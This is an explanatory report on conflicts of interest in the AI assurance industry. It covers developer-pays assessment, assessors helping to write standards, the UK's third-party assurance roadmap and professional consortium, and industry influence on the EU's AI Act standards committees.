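# Conflicts of interest in an AI assurance industry that helps write its own standards

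## What is AI assurance, and where can its interests conflict?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the company behind it, meets stated expectations. It includes tests of how often a model makes mistakes, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), impact assessments that try to predict a system's effects on people before its release, and audits of a company's records and procedures. Developers, the companies that build AI systems, do much of this work themselves. They also bring in assessors, the outside people or firms that test, audit, verify or certify a system or its developer.

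The developer usually chooses and pays the assessor, and many assessors also help write the standards they assess against. Either arrangement can create a conflict of interest, because the assessor may gain from a particular verdict or a particular set of rules. A conflict of interest arises from an assessor's position and does not prove misconduct. An assessor with a stake in the outcome may still judge honestly, but the people who rely on its verdict cannot easily tell whether it has.

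### Testing, audit, certification and accreditation

Suppose a developer has built a model that ranks job applications, and hires a firm to check it against a standard on bias. A standard is a written set of requirements or methods for assessing something. This one might specify how to compare the rates at which the model shortlists men and women, how large a gap is acceptable, and what records the developer must keep.

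The firm first tests the model by feeding it a few thousand applications under a fixed procedure and counting how many it shortlists from each group. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a shared vocabulary for this kind of work from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines testing as the determination of one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. A test can therefore end with a number and no judgment of whether that number is good enough.

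An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The firm would examine its test results together with the training data, the developer's records and interviews with staff, then report how far the model and the company meet the standard. According to ISO/IEC, the requirements must be defined before the audit begins so that the auditor can gather the relevant information. The people who write those requirements therefore help determine the result in advance.

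If the model passes, the firm may issue a certificate. Certification is an assessor's formal statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. Accreditation is a recognised body's confirmation that the assessor is competent and impartial. In the UK, that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The ISO/IEC definition, which the European data-infrastructure association Gaia-X reproduces in *Accreditation*, also includes consistent operation and limits the confirmation to specific activities. A firm could therefore be accredited to certify management systems but not to test models. Accreditation does not retest the hiring model or change how strong the bias standard is.

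Practitioners use these terms less consistently. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 professionals and experts and found no coherent set of activities that all of them would call AI assurance. Those with a background in financial services wanted to reserve "audit" for its precise regulatory meaning, while others used it as shorthand with clients. "Certification" can refer to a trained auditor or to a finished product. In a UK public survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before they reach the market.

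Another distinction comes from accounting. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as looking at a system's outcomes, mostly after release, to find what is wrong. Assurance includes audits but also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life, and aims to help them improve it. That help is attractive, but it makes the assessor less independent, because an assessor that spends a year helping to repair a model will then be reporting partly on its own advice.

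### The developer, the customer and the third party

The developer could check the hiring model, as could an employer thinking of buying it or an outsider with no interest in making or using it. ISO and IEC call these first-, second- and third-party assessment. An outside consultant who acts for the developer and under its control still counts as first-party. A regulator that protects users counts as second-party because it represents them.

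The firm in the example is hard to classify because it is a separate company but the developer pays it. ISO/IEC warn against confusing their labels with the legal parties to a contract, so a fee does not by itself stop the firm from being a third party. Groves and colleagues, however, call an assessor second-party if it has a contract with the company it assesses, and third-party only if it has no such contract, as when a government appoints the auditor. They concede that the distinction blurs in practice and that people call both kinds of work an "independent audit". Kim and colleagues use the loosest of these definitions, counting anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party.

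The same firm doing the same paid work can therefore count as a second party or a third party, depending on which definition is used. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) takes payment into account by grouping auditors into three categories: the developer's own staff; outsiders whom the developer selects or pays; and outsiders independent of the developer, such as public bodies, publicly appointed auditors, academics and civil society groups. Below, "third party" is used in the broad ISO/IEC sense, which does not specify who pays.

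"Independence" also has a narrow and a wide meaning. The ISO/IEC vocabulary uses the narrow one, freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and has a separate term, impartiality, for objectivity about the outcome. The wide meaning, which matters for conflicts of interest, is freedom from financial, personal or organisational ties that could bias an assessor's judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would think could bias it. A firm that earns half its income from one developer but takes no orders from it is independent only in the narrow sense.

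### Why outsiders' verdicts are in demand

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI, gives two reasons why developers' own checks are not enough. Developers know their systems best and can examine them more deeply than outsiders can, but staff who work closely together can miss or play down the same dangers. And a company racing to release a product may press its safety team to narrow the scope of a check or sign off early. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, so its case for them should be discounted somewhat. As evidence, though, it reports that government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

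Buyers want a shared outside assessment because it spares each of them from examining AI systems themselves. Few employers have the staff to examine a hiring model, let alone a general-purpose one. Without an outside assessment, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost. Insurers face a similar difficulty because AI risks are new and hard to price, and some have excluded AI harms from their policies. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits could supply the standardised data that underwriting needs. The British technology trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that insurers already consider assurance practices when deciding on cover, that investors require assurance evidence before committing money, and that procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. As a trade body, techUK has its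 own interest in a growing market, and it gives no figures for how common these practices are.

Governments want a way to check compliance without hiring every specialist themselves. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government also hopes that independent verification will speed AI adoption, and notes that the public cares as much about who does an assessment as about how they do it.

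Developers have their own reasons for using outside assessors. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of the leading developers, these assessors can examine a safety conclusion using a different method, or can add expertise and staff during a busy period of testing. In the second role the assessor is closer to a contractor than to a judge, and ISO/IEC would class the work as first-party if the developer controlled it. A developer that announces that outside experts tested its model could be describing either role.

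Outside assessment can still be inaccurate. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), expects it to reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal review, but warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Evaluators' access is also limited. Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, most could only send a model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can.

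### The chain of roles

A certificate involves several parties with different jobs. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, written by ISO and IEC committees on which national standards bodies sit. An accreditation body vouches for the firms that certify against the standard, and UKAS is developing accreditation for this purpose. The company seeking certification pays one of these firms to examine it, and customers, insurers, investors and regulators rely on the certificate.

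The people who ultimately depend on an assessment being correct usually don't choose or pay the assessor, and they rarely see the contract. Brundage and colleagues found that in assessments of the most capable models, the terms are customized and confidential, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

One organization can have more than one role in the chain. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the "owner" of an assessment scheme (the requirements, methods and rules that assessors follow) is whoever develops and maintains it. The owner can be an assessment firm, a group of such firms, a trade association or a government authority. The vocabulary also distinguishes a scheme's "participants", who work under its rules but have no part in making them, from its "members", who help develop, revise or approve them. An assessor that is also a member therefore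 helps set the rules it follows.

Stein and colleagues divide the assessment itself into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, and point out that a different body can do each step. In the hiring example, a public agency might design the bias test, the developer might run it on its own machines, and an outside firm might judge the results. Asking only whether "the auditor" is independent can obscure differences in independence between the steps.

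### Who is in the market

Large accounting firms have long experience of auditing and existing relationships with corporate clients. Helen Brand, chief executive of the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, wrote in a paper from EY (2025), one of the biggest of these firms, that AI assessments "need to be led by professionals with the right skills and ethical foundation", a description that would include her association's members.

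Certification bodies came to AI assurance from product safety and management systems. BSI, the UK's national standards body, publishes standards, including the British edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary. It also sells an algorithm auditing and dataset testing service, which the UK government describes as using an ISO/IEC document to measure bias. BSI's example shows how ordinary it is for one organisation to have both lines of business, though it is not evidence that either is unsound.

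Specialist start-ups tend to sell one service. Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well a model's safeguards withstand attack, and BABL AI audits hiring tools. BABL AI also trains and certifies AI auditors under its own programme, so it helps decide who counts as qualified in its own field. The UK government counts more than 500 companies in the country's wider assurance market.

The non-profit evaluators are few and small, and concentrate on the most capable models. METR, which had 21 to 50 staff when Brundage and colleagues wrote, has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and SecureBio looks at biological risks. Government institutes work on the same models with public money. The UK's AI Security Institute reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has considerably less.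 Brundage and colleagues estimate that the dedicated safety-evaluation workforce is a few hundred people.

### The two conflicts

The payment conflict arises because the assessed company chooses and pays its own assessor, an arrangement called developer-pays. The firm that checks the hiring model wants the developer to hire it again next year, and the developer knows this. Brundage and colleagues warn that when assessors compete for contracts from the companies they judge, their work risks becoming "rubber stamping", through unconscious bias as much as deliberate favour. Refusing fees does not entirely remove the pressure. An evaluator funded by philanthropy still needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and after a harsh report the developer could refuse access to the next one.

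The rule-writing conflict arises because the assessor or its clients shape the criteria. A developer has reason to prefer a standard it already meets, and an assessor one that requires the services it sells. The danger is capture, in which a rule-making process comes to serve the parties it regulates or those selling services under it. Groves and colleagues found that their interviewees agreed on the value of common standards but disagreed over who should set them, with participants from several organisations proposing their own. The same happened when the researchers asked who should certify assurance professionals.

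One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the wording of some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 meant he or she "could comply by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". New York City's rules on hiring algorithms require a bias audit built around the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Another interviewee objected that this measure ignores the tool's overall accuracy. A tool that chose badly but at equal rates across groups would therefore look fine. The city, not an assessor, set that criterion, but the case shows that an honest auditor can return a reassuring result because of what the rules leave out.

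There is still a good argument for including assessors and developers in writing standards, since they know which tests work and what a requirement would mean in practice. Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees also thought a credible outside standard protects assessors' independence, because they can point to it when a client dislikes a finding. The payment and rule-writing conflicts together put that protection at risk. If the payment conflict exists alone, outsiders can still compare a lenient verdict with a standard that neither the assessor nor the developer wrote. An assessor who owes the developer nothing can still report that a standard is too weak, even if the rule-writing conflict remains. When both conflicts are present, a lenient verdict can correctly apply a lenient standard, and the people best placed to notice have reasons not to report it.

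## What does the UK roadmap set up, and who will write the rules?

On 3 September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the UK ministry responsible for AI, published a roadmap to expand the country's market for third-party AI assessment and raise its quality. The roadmap places no legal duty on developers or assessors. DSIT promised £11 million for new assessment methods and a consortium that would write a code of ethics for assessors, define the skills they need and map the information they should have access to. The code is the most relevant of these measures to conflicts of interest, because it could limit what assessors may accept from clients and because the organisations drafting it have interests of their own.

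### The market and how DSIT measured it

The UK government estimates that the AI assurance market had 524 companies and produced £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024 (the value of what firms produce, minus the goods and services used to produce it). It believes gross value added could pass £18.8 billion by 2035, provided the country removes the barriers to wider AI adoption.

The first two numbers come from a study by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which DSIT commissioned and published in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). Only 84 of the 524 companies specialise in AI assurance, and they contribute £0.36 billion, a little over a third of the total. Another 182 are diversified firms with other lines of business, 33 are companies that adopted AI and assess it in-house, and the remaining 225 are AI developers. DSIT suggests that developers dominate supply because they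 can see how they built and tested their models, which outsiders often cannot.

So the headline figure is of little use for measuring outside assessment. In the roadmap, the UK government concedes that third-party firms make up "a relatively small portion" of the market, but gives no percentage. Specialists make up 16 per cent of the companies, but that is only a rough guide to the third-party share, since an accounting firm in the diversified group can also act as a third party. The roadmap also gives a count of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", with no explanation of how this relates to the 524.

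The forecast for 2035 is less well supported. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* extends the growth of the previous five years to reach £6.53 billion, even if many of the present obstacles remain. That is growth of roughly 18 or 19 per cent a year, whereas reaching £18.8 billion would take about 30 per cent a year for eleven years. The government states the condition for the higher figure but shows no calculation. In *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (UK Parliament, 2025), the minister Feryal Clark presented that figure as an upper limit ("as much as"). At the consortium's launch in June 2026, Sue Daley of techUK spoke of six-fold growth "if market barriers are addressed", though Frontier Economics expected close to that with many of the barriers still in place.

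### Three ways to vouch for an assessor

DSIT had good reason to worry about quality. When it wrote the roadmap, none of the existing certificates in AI assurance skills came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, had found that 38 per cent of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used measures that could cause harm. A developer choosing an assessor therefore had little to judge by except reputation and price.

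The UK government considered three remedies. Under professionalisation, the individual auditor who checks the hiring model would hold a certificate, or appear on a register after an authority had judged their skills and experience against professional standards, as happens with dentists and teachers. Under process certification, the firm's method of carrying out a bias audit would receive a quality mark. Under accreditation, UKAS would vouch for the firm itself. DSIT excluded the certification of AI products, such as the hiring model, from the exercise.

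The roadmap judged process certification premature. Assessors often combine several methods for one client, and certifying a fixed procedure makes it harder to change as knowledge improves. A quality mark could also suggest that experts agree on a method when they do not. Cost was another objection. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, took six months to a year on average, and the expense kept many firms out.

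Accreditation is difficult because UKAS needs written standards to accredit against, and few exist for AI. Assessors' services also vary so much that one general set of requirements would be hard to write. UKAS was already piloting accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems, but DSIT considered the scope too narrow to raise quality across the market soon.

The remaining option was professionalisation, which would let firms advertise qualified staff and give newcomers a recognisable route into the work. The UK Cyber Security Council offered a working model in a related field. DSIT still thought it too early to create a regulated professional body, so it chose to do preparatory work first. It suggested auditing as the initial speciality because it is relatively mature.

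The choice makes practical sense, but it postpones the only one of the three remedies that includes a check on the assessment firm's impartiality. A professional code applies to individual auditors, but the firm collects the fee, chooses which clients to pursue and decides whom to promote. An auditor under pressure could cite the code, but if registration is voluntary, the firm could give the work to an unregistered colleague.

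### The consortium's tasks

DSIT announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. The consortium has an initial term of one year and is led by BCS, the professional body for computing. The consortium's chair is Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, and its vice-chair is Sharron Gunn, BCS's chief executive.

The planned code of ethics is voluntary but backed by the government. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, its working group should "embed standards for behaviour, independence and accountability". The group must also decide how practitioners will show that they follow the code, which BCS thinks will probably be through a professional register. A register would at least allow its keeper to penalise practitioners who break the code by striking them off. How much that would hurt them depends on whether clients, insurers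 or government buyers insist on registered assessors.

A second group is writing the skills and competencies framework. DSIT had asked the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, what auditors need to know. Its researchers concluded that auditors must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. They also concluded that firms mostly train their own staff because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. The framework will influence who gets work, because established certification bodies would benefit from a heavy emphasis on management systems, and specialist start-ups from an emphasis on testing models by attacking them.

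The third task is to map the information that each kind of assessment requires. An assessor may need training data, a model's outputs, its internal parameters, records of changes after release, or only documents about how the company governs its AI. At present the developer largely decides what to hand over. The UK government says developers may hold material back to protect commercial secrets, because they put delivery first, or because they do not recognise the risks. The government plans to turn the map into guidelines and later look for ways to put them into practice. This could help with the payment conflict, although DSIT does not present it that way. If published guidelines state that a bias audit requires training data, an assessor can insist on seeing it without appearing more difficult than its rivals.

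Of two further groups, one is looking at data standards and the other at the long-term future of the profession, including internal as well as third-party assurance. A developer's employee cannot be independent of the developer in the way an outside assessor could be, so a single code covering both would need separate rules for each, or a definition of independence loose enough to fit the employee.

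As far as public statements show, none of this work had been published by late 2026. *One year on* (2026), the trade association techUK's announcement of a September conference, described the code, the framework and the information map as under way. On 30 November, Buckley wrote for techUK in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) that the consortium "is driving work on the profession", but mentioned no published draft.

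### Who is drafting, and what they bring

The core group consists of six organisations and two independent experts. The organisations are BCS, UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of data and AI. The experts are the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith, another BCS fellow. There are also observers, whom BCS does not name, and an industry advisory group led by techUK.

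The core group includes no developers, and its only obvious seller of AI assessments is BSI, which sells algorithm audits. That is better than it might have been, but several members still stand to gain from particular outcomes. BCS had long campaigned for professional registration. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 adults, reported by the Engineering Council, 82 per cent thought people in high-impact AI roles should be registered, and half said that an independent body "such as BCS" should uphold ethical and technical standards. BCS used the results to argue that registration should be essential. DSIT then cited BCS's call for registration as a sign of growing demand for professionalisation, and BCS welcomed the roadmap as reflecting its members' "long-standing recommendations". BCS now leads the body that will recommend how registration should work, and it could be a natural candidate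 to keep the register.

The members quoted in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* similarly recommended what their own organisations supply. BSI's chief executive put her faith in international standards and the infrastructure around them. The Chartered Quality Institute wanted AI assurance "anchored in established quality management principles", and NPL wanted a profession "grounded in rigorous measurement". Each may be right, and a consortium without specialists would be useless.

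The companies that pay for assessments have a separate way to influence the rules. techUK described its job as making sure that the voice of "the companies building, buying and deploying AI is embedded throughout the process", and wanted industry's insight in every workstream. Daley said the advisory group would help keep the code of ethics "grounded in how industry operates today". Developers can help by telling the drafters which demands are impossible. But a code on independence may need to change how industry operates, and some of the firms giving advice will be the clients whose influence it ought to restrain. The core group has no trade union, consumer organisation or patients' group to argue the other side, so much of that work falls to the Ada Lovelace Institute and the two experts.

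NPL, the national authority on measurement, runs a new Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to make assessment results comparable and help firms bring testing tools to market. techUK lists both NPL and the AI Security Institute, the government's own tester of advanced models, as anchors of this measurement work, though the institute is not a core member of the consortium.

The centre may also take up most of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, the £11 million that DSIT promised for new ways of assessing highly capable AI. The roadmap scheduled the first round of applications for spring 2026. In January NPL announced that its centre would be "a cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* described the centre as part of the £11 million. The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), shows a four-year award to NPL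 worth £10.5 million before tax. DSIT awarded it without competition because it judged that no other supplier was technically suitable. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, very little remains for anyone else. In September techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", so other applicants may yet receive some money.

NPL's contract includes helping industry develop, validate and verify new assurance products. If NPL helps a company build a testing tool and then verifies that the tool works, it faces a small version of the self-review problem that arises when an assessor advises its own client. NPL may well separate the two jobs. The notice also records that DSIT assessed this purchase for conflicts of interest. DSIT's plan for the assurance market includes no equivalent check when a developer buys an assessment.

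### The missing barrier

DSIT's roadmap lists quality, skills, information access and innovation as four barriers to a trusted market. It does not list payment by the assessed company as a barrier, and it never discusses conflicts of interest.

The omission is odd because DSIT had reported a similar concern a year earlier. In focus groups for its 2024 study, 35 members of the public felt that assurance would not be trustworthy if only a profit-motivated developer delivered it. One participant wanted "a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff". Thirty-five people are too few to establish what the public thinks, but their reasoning is sound, and DSIT added that in-house assessors may tolerate more risk than the people who use a system. It concluded that the country needed more third-party assurance, but did not ask whether being paid by the developer could give a third party the same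 profit motive.

The 2024 study also found that most buyers of AI assurance wanted to protect their reputation, and a client with that aim has more use for a favourable report than a thorough one. Consulting, advice and training made up one of the two main product groups. Larger providers tended to combine audits with tailored recommendations, which creates a risk that they will review the results of their own advice.

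A code could address these problems by requiring assessors to disclose who pays them, limiting how much of a firm's income may come from one client, or stopping a firm from auditing work it has advised on. Nothing the consortium's members had published by the end of November 2026 commits them to any of these measures. Only the word "independence" in the working group's instructions clearly leaves room for them. BCS does not define the word, and its account of the group's tasks does not mention fees or consultancy for audited clients. It also gives no rule for balancing the consortium's membership and no procedure for members who have a stake in a decision. Buckley's paper ends with four priorities for government, including flexible certification routes for practitioners and shared expectations among regulators, but none addresses who pays the assessor. The code is unfinished, so it could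 still include such rules.

### The case for going slowly, and the case against

DSIT has reasonable grounds for caution. Most of the specialist firms are very small. If a code barred any client from providing more than 15 per cent of an assessor's income, a start-up would need at least seven clients to comply, and a rule meant to protect independence might leave the market to large accounting firms. Outside assessment is also largely voluntary in the UK, so developers that find the rules too onerous can go without it. With so few settled standards, a strict regime could enforce the wrong practices. Growth and quality also support each other to some extent, because assessors will struggle to sell certificates that nobody trusts.

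The Ada Lovelace Institute also favours professionalisation, but sees more danger in leaving its content to the market. It published the interview study by Groves and colleagues in July 2025, as governments were becoming less willing to regulate AI. The study examined whether reputation, customer trust and investors' demands could persuade companies to pay for assurance without a legal obligation. It found some promise in these incentives, but interviewees doubted they would be enough without regulation, particularly rules on who is liable for harm. One person who worked on audit certification thought widespread compulsory auditing would be the most direct route to a profession.

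The institute was also concerned about who defines good practice. As quoted in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*, it described standards as "far from being an apolitical process", because they let interested parties influence what assurance covers. Too narrow a definition would miss risks and fall behind the technology, but practitioners would lack a common body of knowledge if they had no shared definition.

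The institute wanted outside enforcement and accountability for cases in which assurance fails or someone thwarts it, and two examples from the car industry show why. A Volvo engineer's 1959 design for the three-point seatbelt became a good public standard. The company waived its patent rights, other manufacturers adopted the design and British law followed. Volkswagen's emissions scandal showed how a company can use internal assurance to whitewash misconduct. AI assessment seems closer to the Volkswagen case, because a buyer can see whether a car has a seatbelt but cannot easily tell whether an auditor looked hard enough. The consortium's voluntary code so far offers no accountability or enforcement beyond the possible threat of removal from a register.

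The institute now helps write that code. Lara Groves, the study's lead author, said it looked forward to "driving the workstream initiatives as a core member". The consortium gains a well-informed critic, and the institute now shares responsibility for the code.

### A promoter that also oversees quality

DSIT wanted the assurance market to grow, but also wanted to stop it from selling poor assessments. These aims usually coincide over the long run but can conflict in the short term. A rule barring firms from consulting for clients they audit would immediately cut some firms' revenue, and the loss would show up in gross value added, the measure ministers quote. Any gain in honesty would be hard to measure and might be visible only as an absence of scandals. An official with both goals could therefore postpone the rule for another year without deliberately favouring the industry.

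The consortium inherited both jobs, so besides drafting the code, it "will advocate for the AI assurance profession and its adoption", according to BCS. Professional bodies commonly promote their profession and discipline its members, and being strict protects the profession's reputation. But a young profession looking for customers has a stronger motive than an old one to keep its entry requirements low.

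In July 2026 a new prime minister abolished DSIT. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. That same week, Penketh wrote in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was still waiting to hear which department the consortium would come under, and that the AI minister would work across both. Neither department is an obvious choice to protect assessors' independence, because the Cabinet Office now leads on spreading AI through the civil service and the business department exists to help firms grow.

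*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the AI Security Institute help set the requirements for assessing AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS then certify the firms that meet them. This would give a larger role in writing the rules to a public body that does not depend on assessment fees. However, the institute does depend on developers' cooperation, since it cannot legally compel them to share unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want it to "help anchor demand for domestic firms" and to help those firms become trusted providers, which would give it a reason to want British assessors to meet the requirements it helped set.

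## How do assessors and developers help write standards elsewhere?

The core group of the UK consortium includes no developers. On the committees that write international and European AI standards, developers' employees edit drafts, chair meetings and lead national delegations, and firms that sell assessments are also represented. Private companies and evaluators also publish their own standards. Where no standard exists, the assessor and its client agree on the criteria. Public records and interviews show fairly well who takes part, but they reveal much less about whether these participants changed what a standard requires.

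### From committee draft to legal force

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies such as BSI, and working groups of experts prepare the drafts. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC created a parallel committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The Danish standards body runs JTC 21's secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*.

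JTC 21's work is unusually important because of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. The Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in the workplace, to manage risks and use suitable data, but it does not specify how much bias is too much or when data are representative enough. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked CEN and CENELEC to supply those details.

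Experts in a working group write the draft, which then goes to a public enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone from a member country can comment at this stage, including people outside the national standards body. The national bodies then vote. If the draft passes, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a developer following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Standards that the Commission has requested for this purpose are called harmonised standards. Developers may prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard is easiest. The Act also lets developers of most high-risk systems assess their own systems, so the standard may be the only part of the assessment that comes from outside the company.

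The standards are late. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the Official Journal did not yet cite any harmonised standards for the AI Act. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. JTC 21 has since adopted a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The Commission said it might issue guidance to fill the gap, but had no plans to write its own specifications unless the finished standards proved inadequate. By October it had proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law that governs European standard-setting. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, on behalf of the industry-facing group OpenForum Europe.

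### Who sits on the committees

Experts usually join JTC 21 through a national standards body. The expert's employer pays a membership fee and asks for a place on the national "mirror committee", which decides how the country will vote. A company with offices in several countries can do this in each of them. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said she had seen an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. An anonymous participant described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and all turned out to have the same line manager.

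The few published membership lists of national committees show that many members come from business. BSI's AI committee had 89 members, of whom more than half came from industry and two from civil society. The Dutch committee had 52 members, 30 of them from industry. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Leading a delegation gives a company's employee a prominent part in the discussion, but it does not give the company control of the country's vote, because the head of a delegation must present the position agreed at home.

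No official list of JTC 21's members and their employers is public. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying, compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as taking part, and added a few from conference profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but the American multinationals sent more people each, with four current employees from Microsoft and four from IBM.

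The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the committee's size at more than 200 and the researchers could not confirm every person's membership. Consultants have more reason than civil servants to report their membership online, because it can win them clients. The true business share could therefore be lower than 55 per cent, although the researchers saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership.

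The categories also don't show which members work for firms that sell assurance. Deloitte and EY, which both sell it, had several representatives each and are counted as consultancies. DEKRA, a German testing and certification company, had two and is counted as a company. Nobody has published a count of members whose employers sell AI assessments. Individual cases are easier to find. For example, the head of technology policy at ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, belongs to BSI's AI committee, according to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*. Consultants on JTC 21 do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

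The Commission has given two different accounts of who takes part. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) described inclusiveness as a priority and said that several officials were following the work. It also acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants, which it called a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In its 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A JTC 21 task group chaired by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) ran the questionnaire, so the survey was not industry-led. But the Commission gave no response rate or breakdown, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. Both accounts could be right if "independents" includes self-employed consultants. The Commission holds no official statistics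 that would settle the matter.

Money affects who can take part, though the membership fee is a smaller obstacle than other costs and delays. Experts typically pay their own travel costs, and one participant from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to documents. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests. They may speak at JTC 21 but not vote, and they have no automatic place at ISO or IEC. The Commission gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million, for work on all kinds of standards. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* lists a foundation, the European AI & Society Fund, as the funder of its task force of nine consumer experts on AI.

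However, one of these groups, the small-business organisation, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the Act. Smaller companies share some of the campaigners' complaints. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) also reports unequal participation and influence on the committees. Kilian runs CertifAI, an AI testing company, so he too has a commercial interest in what the standards require.

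### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented attempt to bring an international standard into European law concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. When Corporate Europe Observatory looked at SC 42, the committee that wrote it, a vice president of Huawei's research arm was the chair, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of the working groups. A Microsoft employee had edited 42001 and was also the editor of JTC 21's work on quality management. An expert who sat on both committees said large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt 42001 as its quality management standard.

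The Commission ruled 42001 unsuitable because it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The same expert said the ISO definition would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

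The editor's employer, the mismatch and the Commission's ruling are on record, but nobody has shown that Microsoft weakened the definition of risk. ISO and IEC expect their standards to use a common definition, so an editor with no commercial interest might have produced the same wording. The companies that wanted 42001 would still have gained a European standard they could already meet, even if they had no part in writing the definition. SC 42's influence on Europe also extends beyond this case. More than a third of the standards in progress at JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, and six of the seven such texts with a named editor had editors from companies.

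Outside the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 has had no comparable public review, and certification against it is already a business. BSI publishes the British edition and has certified companies against it, including KPMG Australia. It also publishes ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for firms that do this certification. Its rules cover impartiality and conflicts of interest, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*. BSI therefore sells both the standard and certification against it, and it hosts the British committee that contributes to such standards. The rules it works under as a certifier come from the same standards system.

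### Why Europe does not exclude conflicted experts

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused, saying this would exclude the companies that build AI systems and deprive the committee of their technical knowledge. It evidently expects people with conflicts of interest to write the standards, and relies on its own review afterwards to catch any resulting problems.

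That makes the reviewer's independence important. The Commission had used EY to assess drafts of earlier standards. EY works for technology companies and has staff on JTC 21, so it could have reviewed AI standards that its own staff had helped write. The Commission confirmed that EY would not assess the AI standards and gave the job to its own officials. Seven of these officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, where they explain the law but do not draft.

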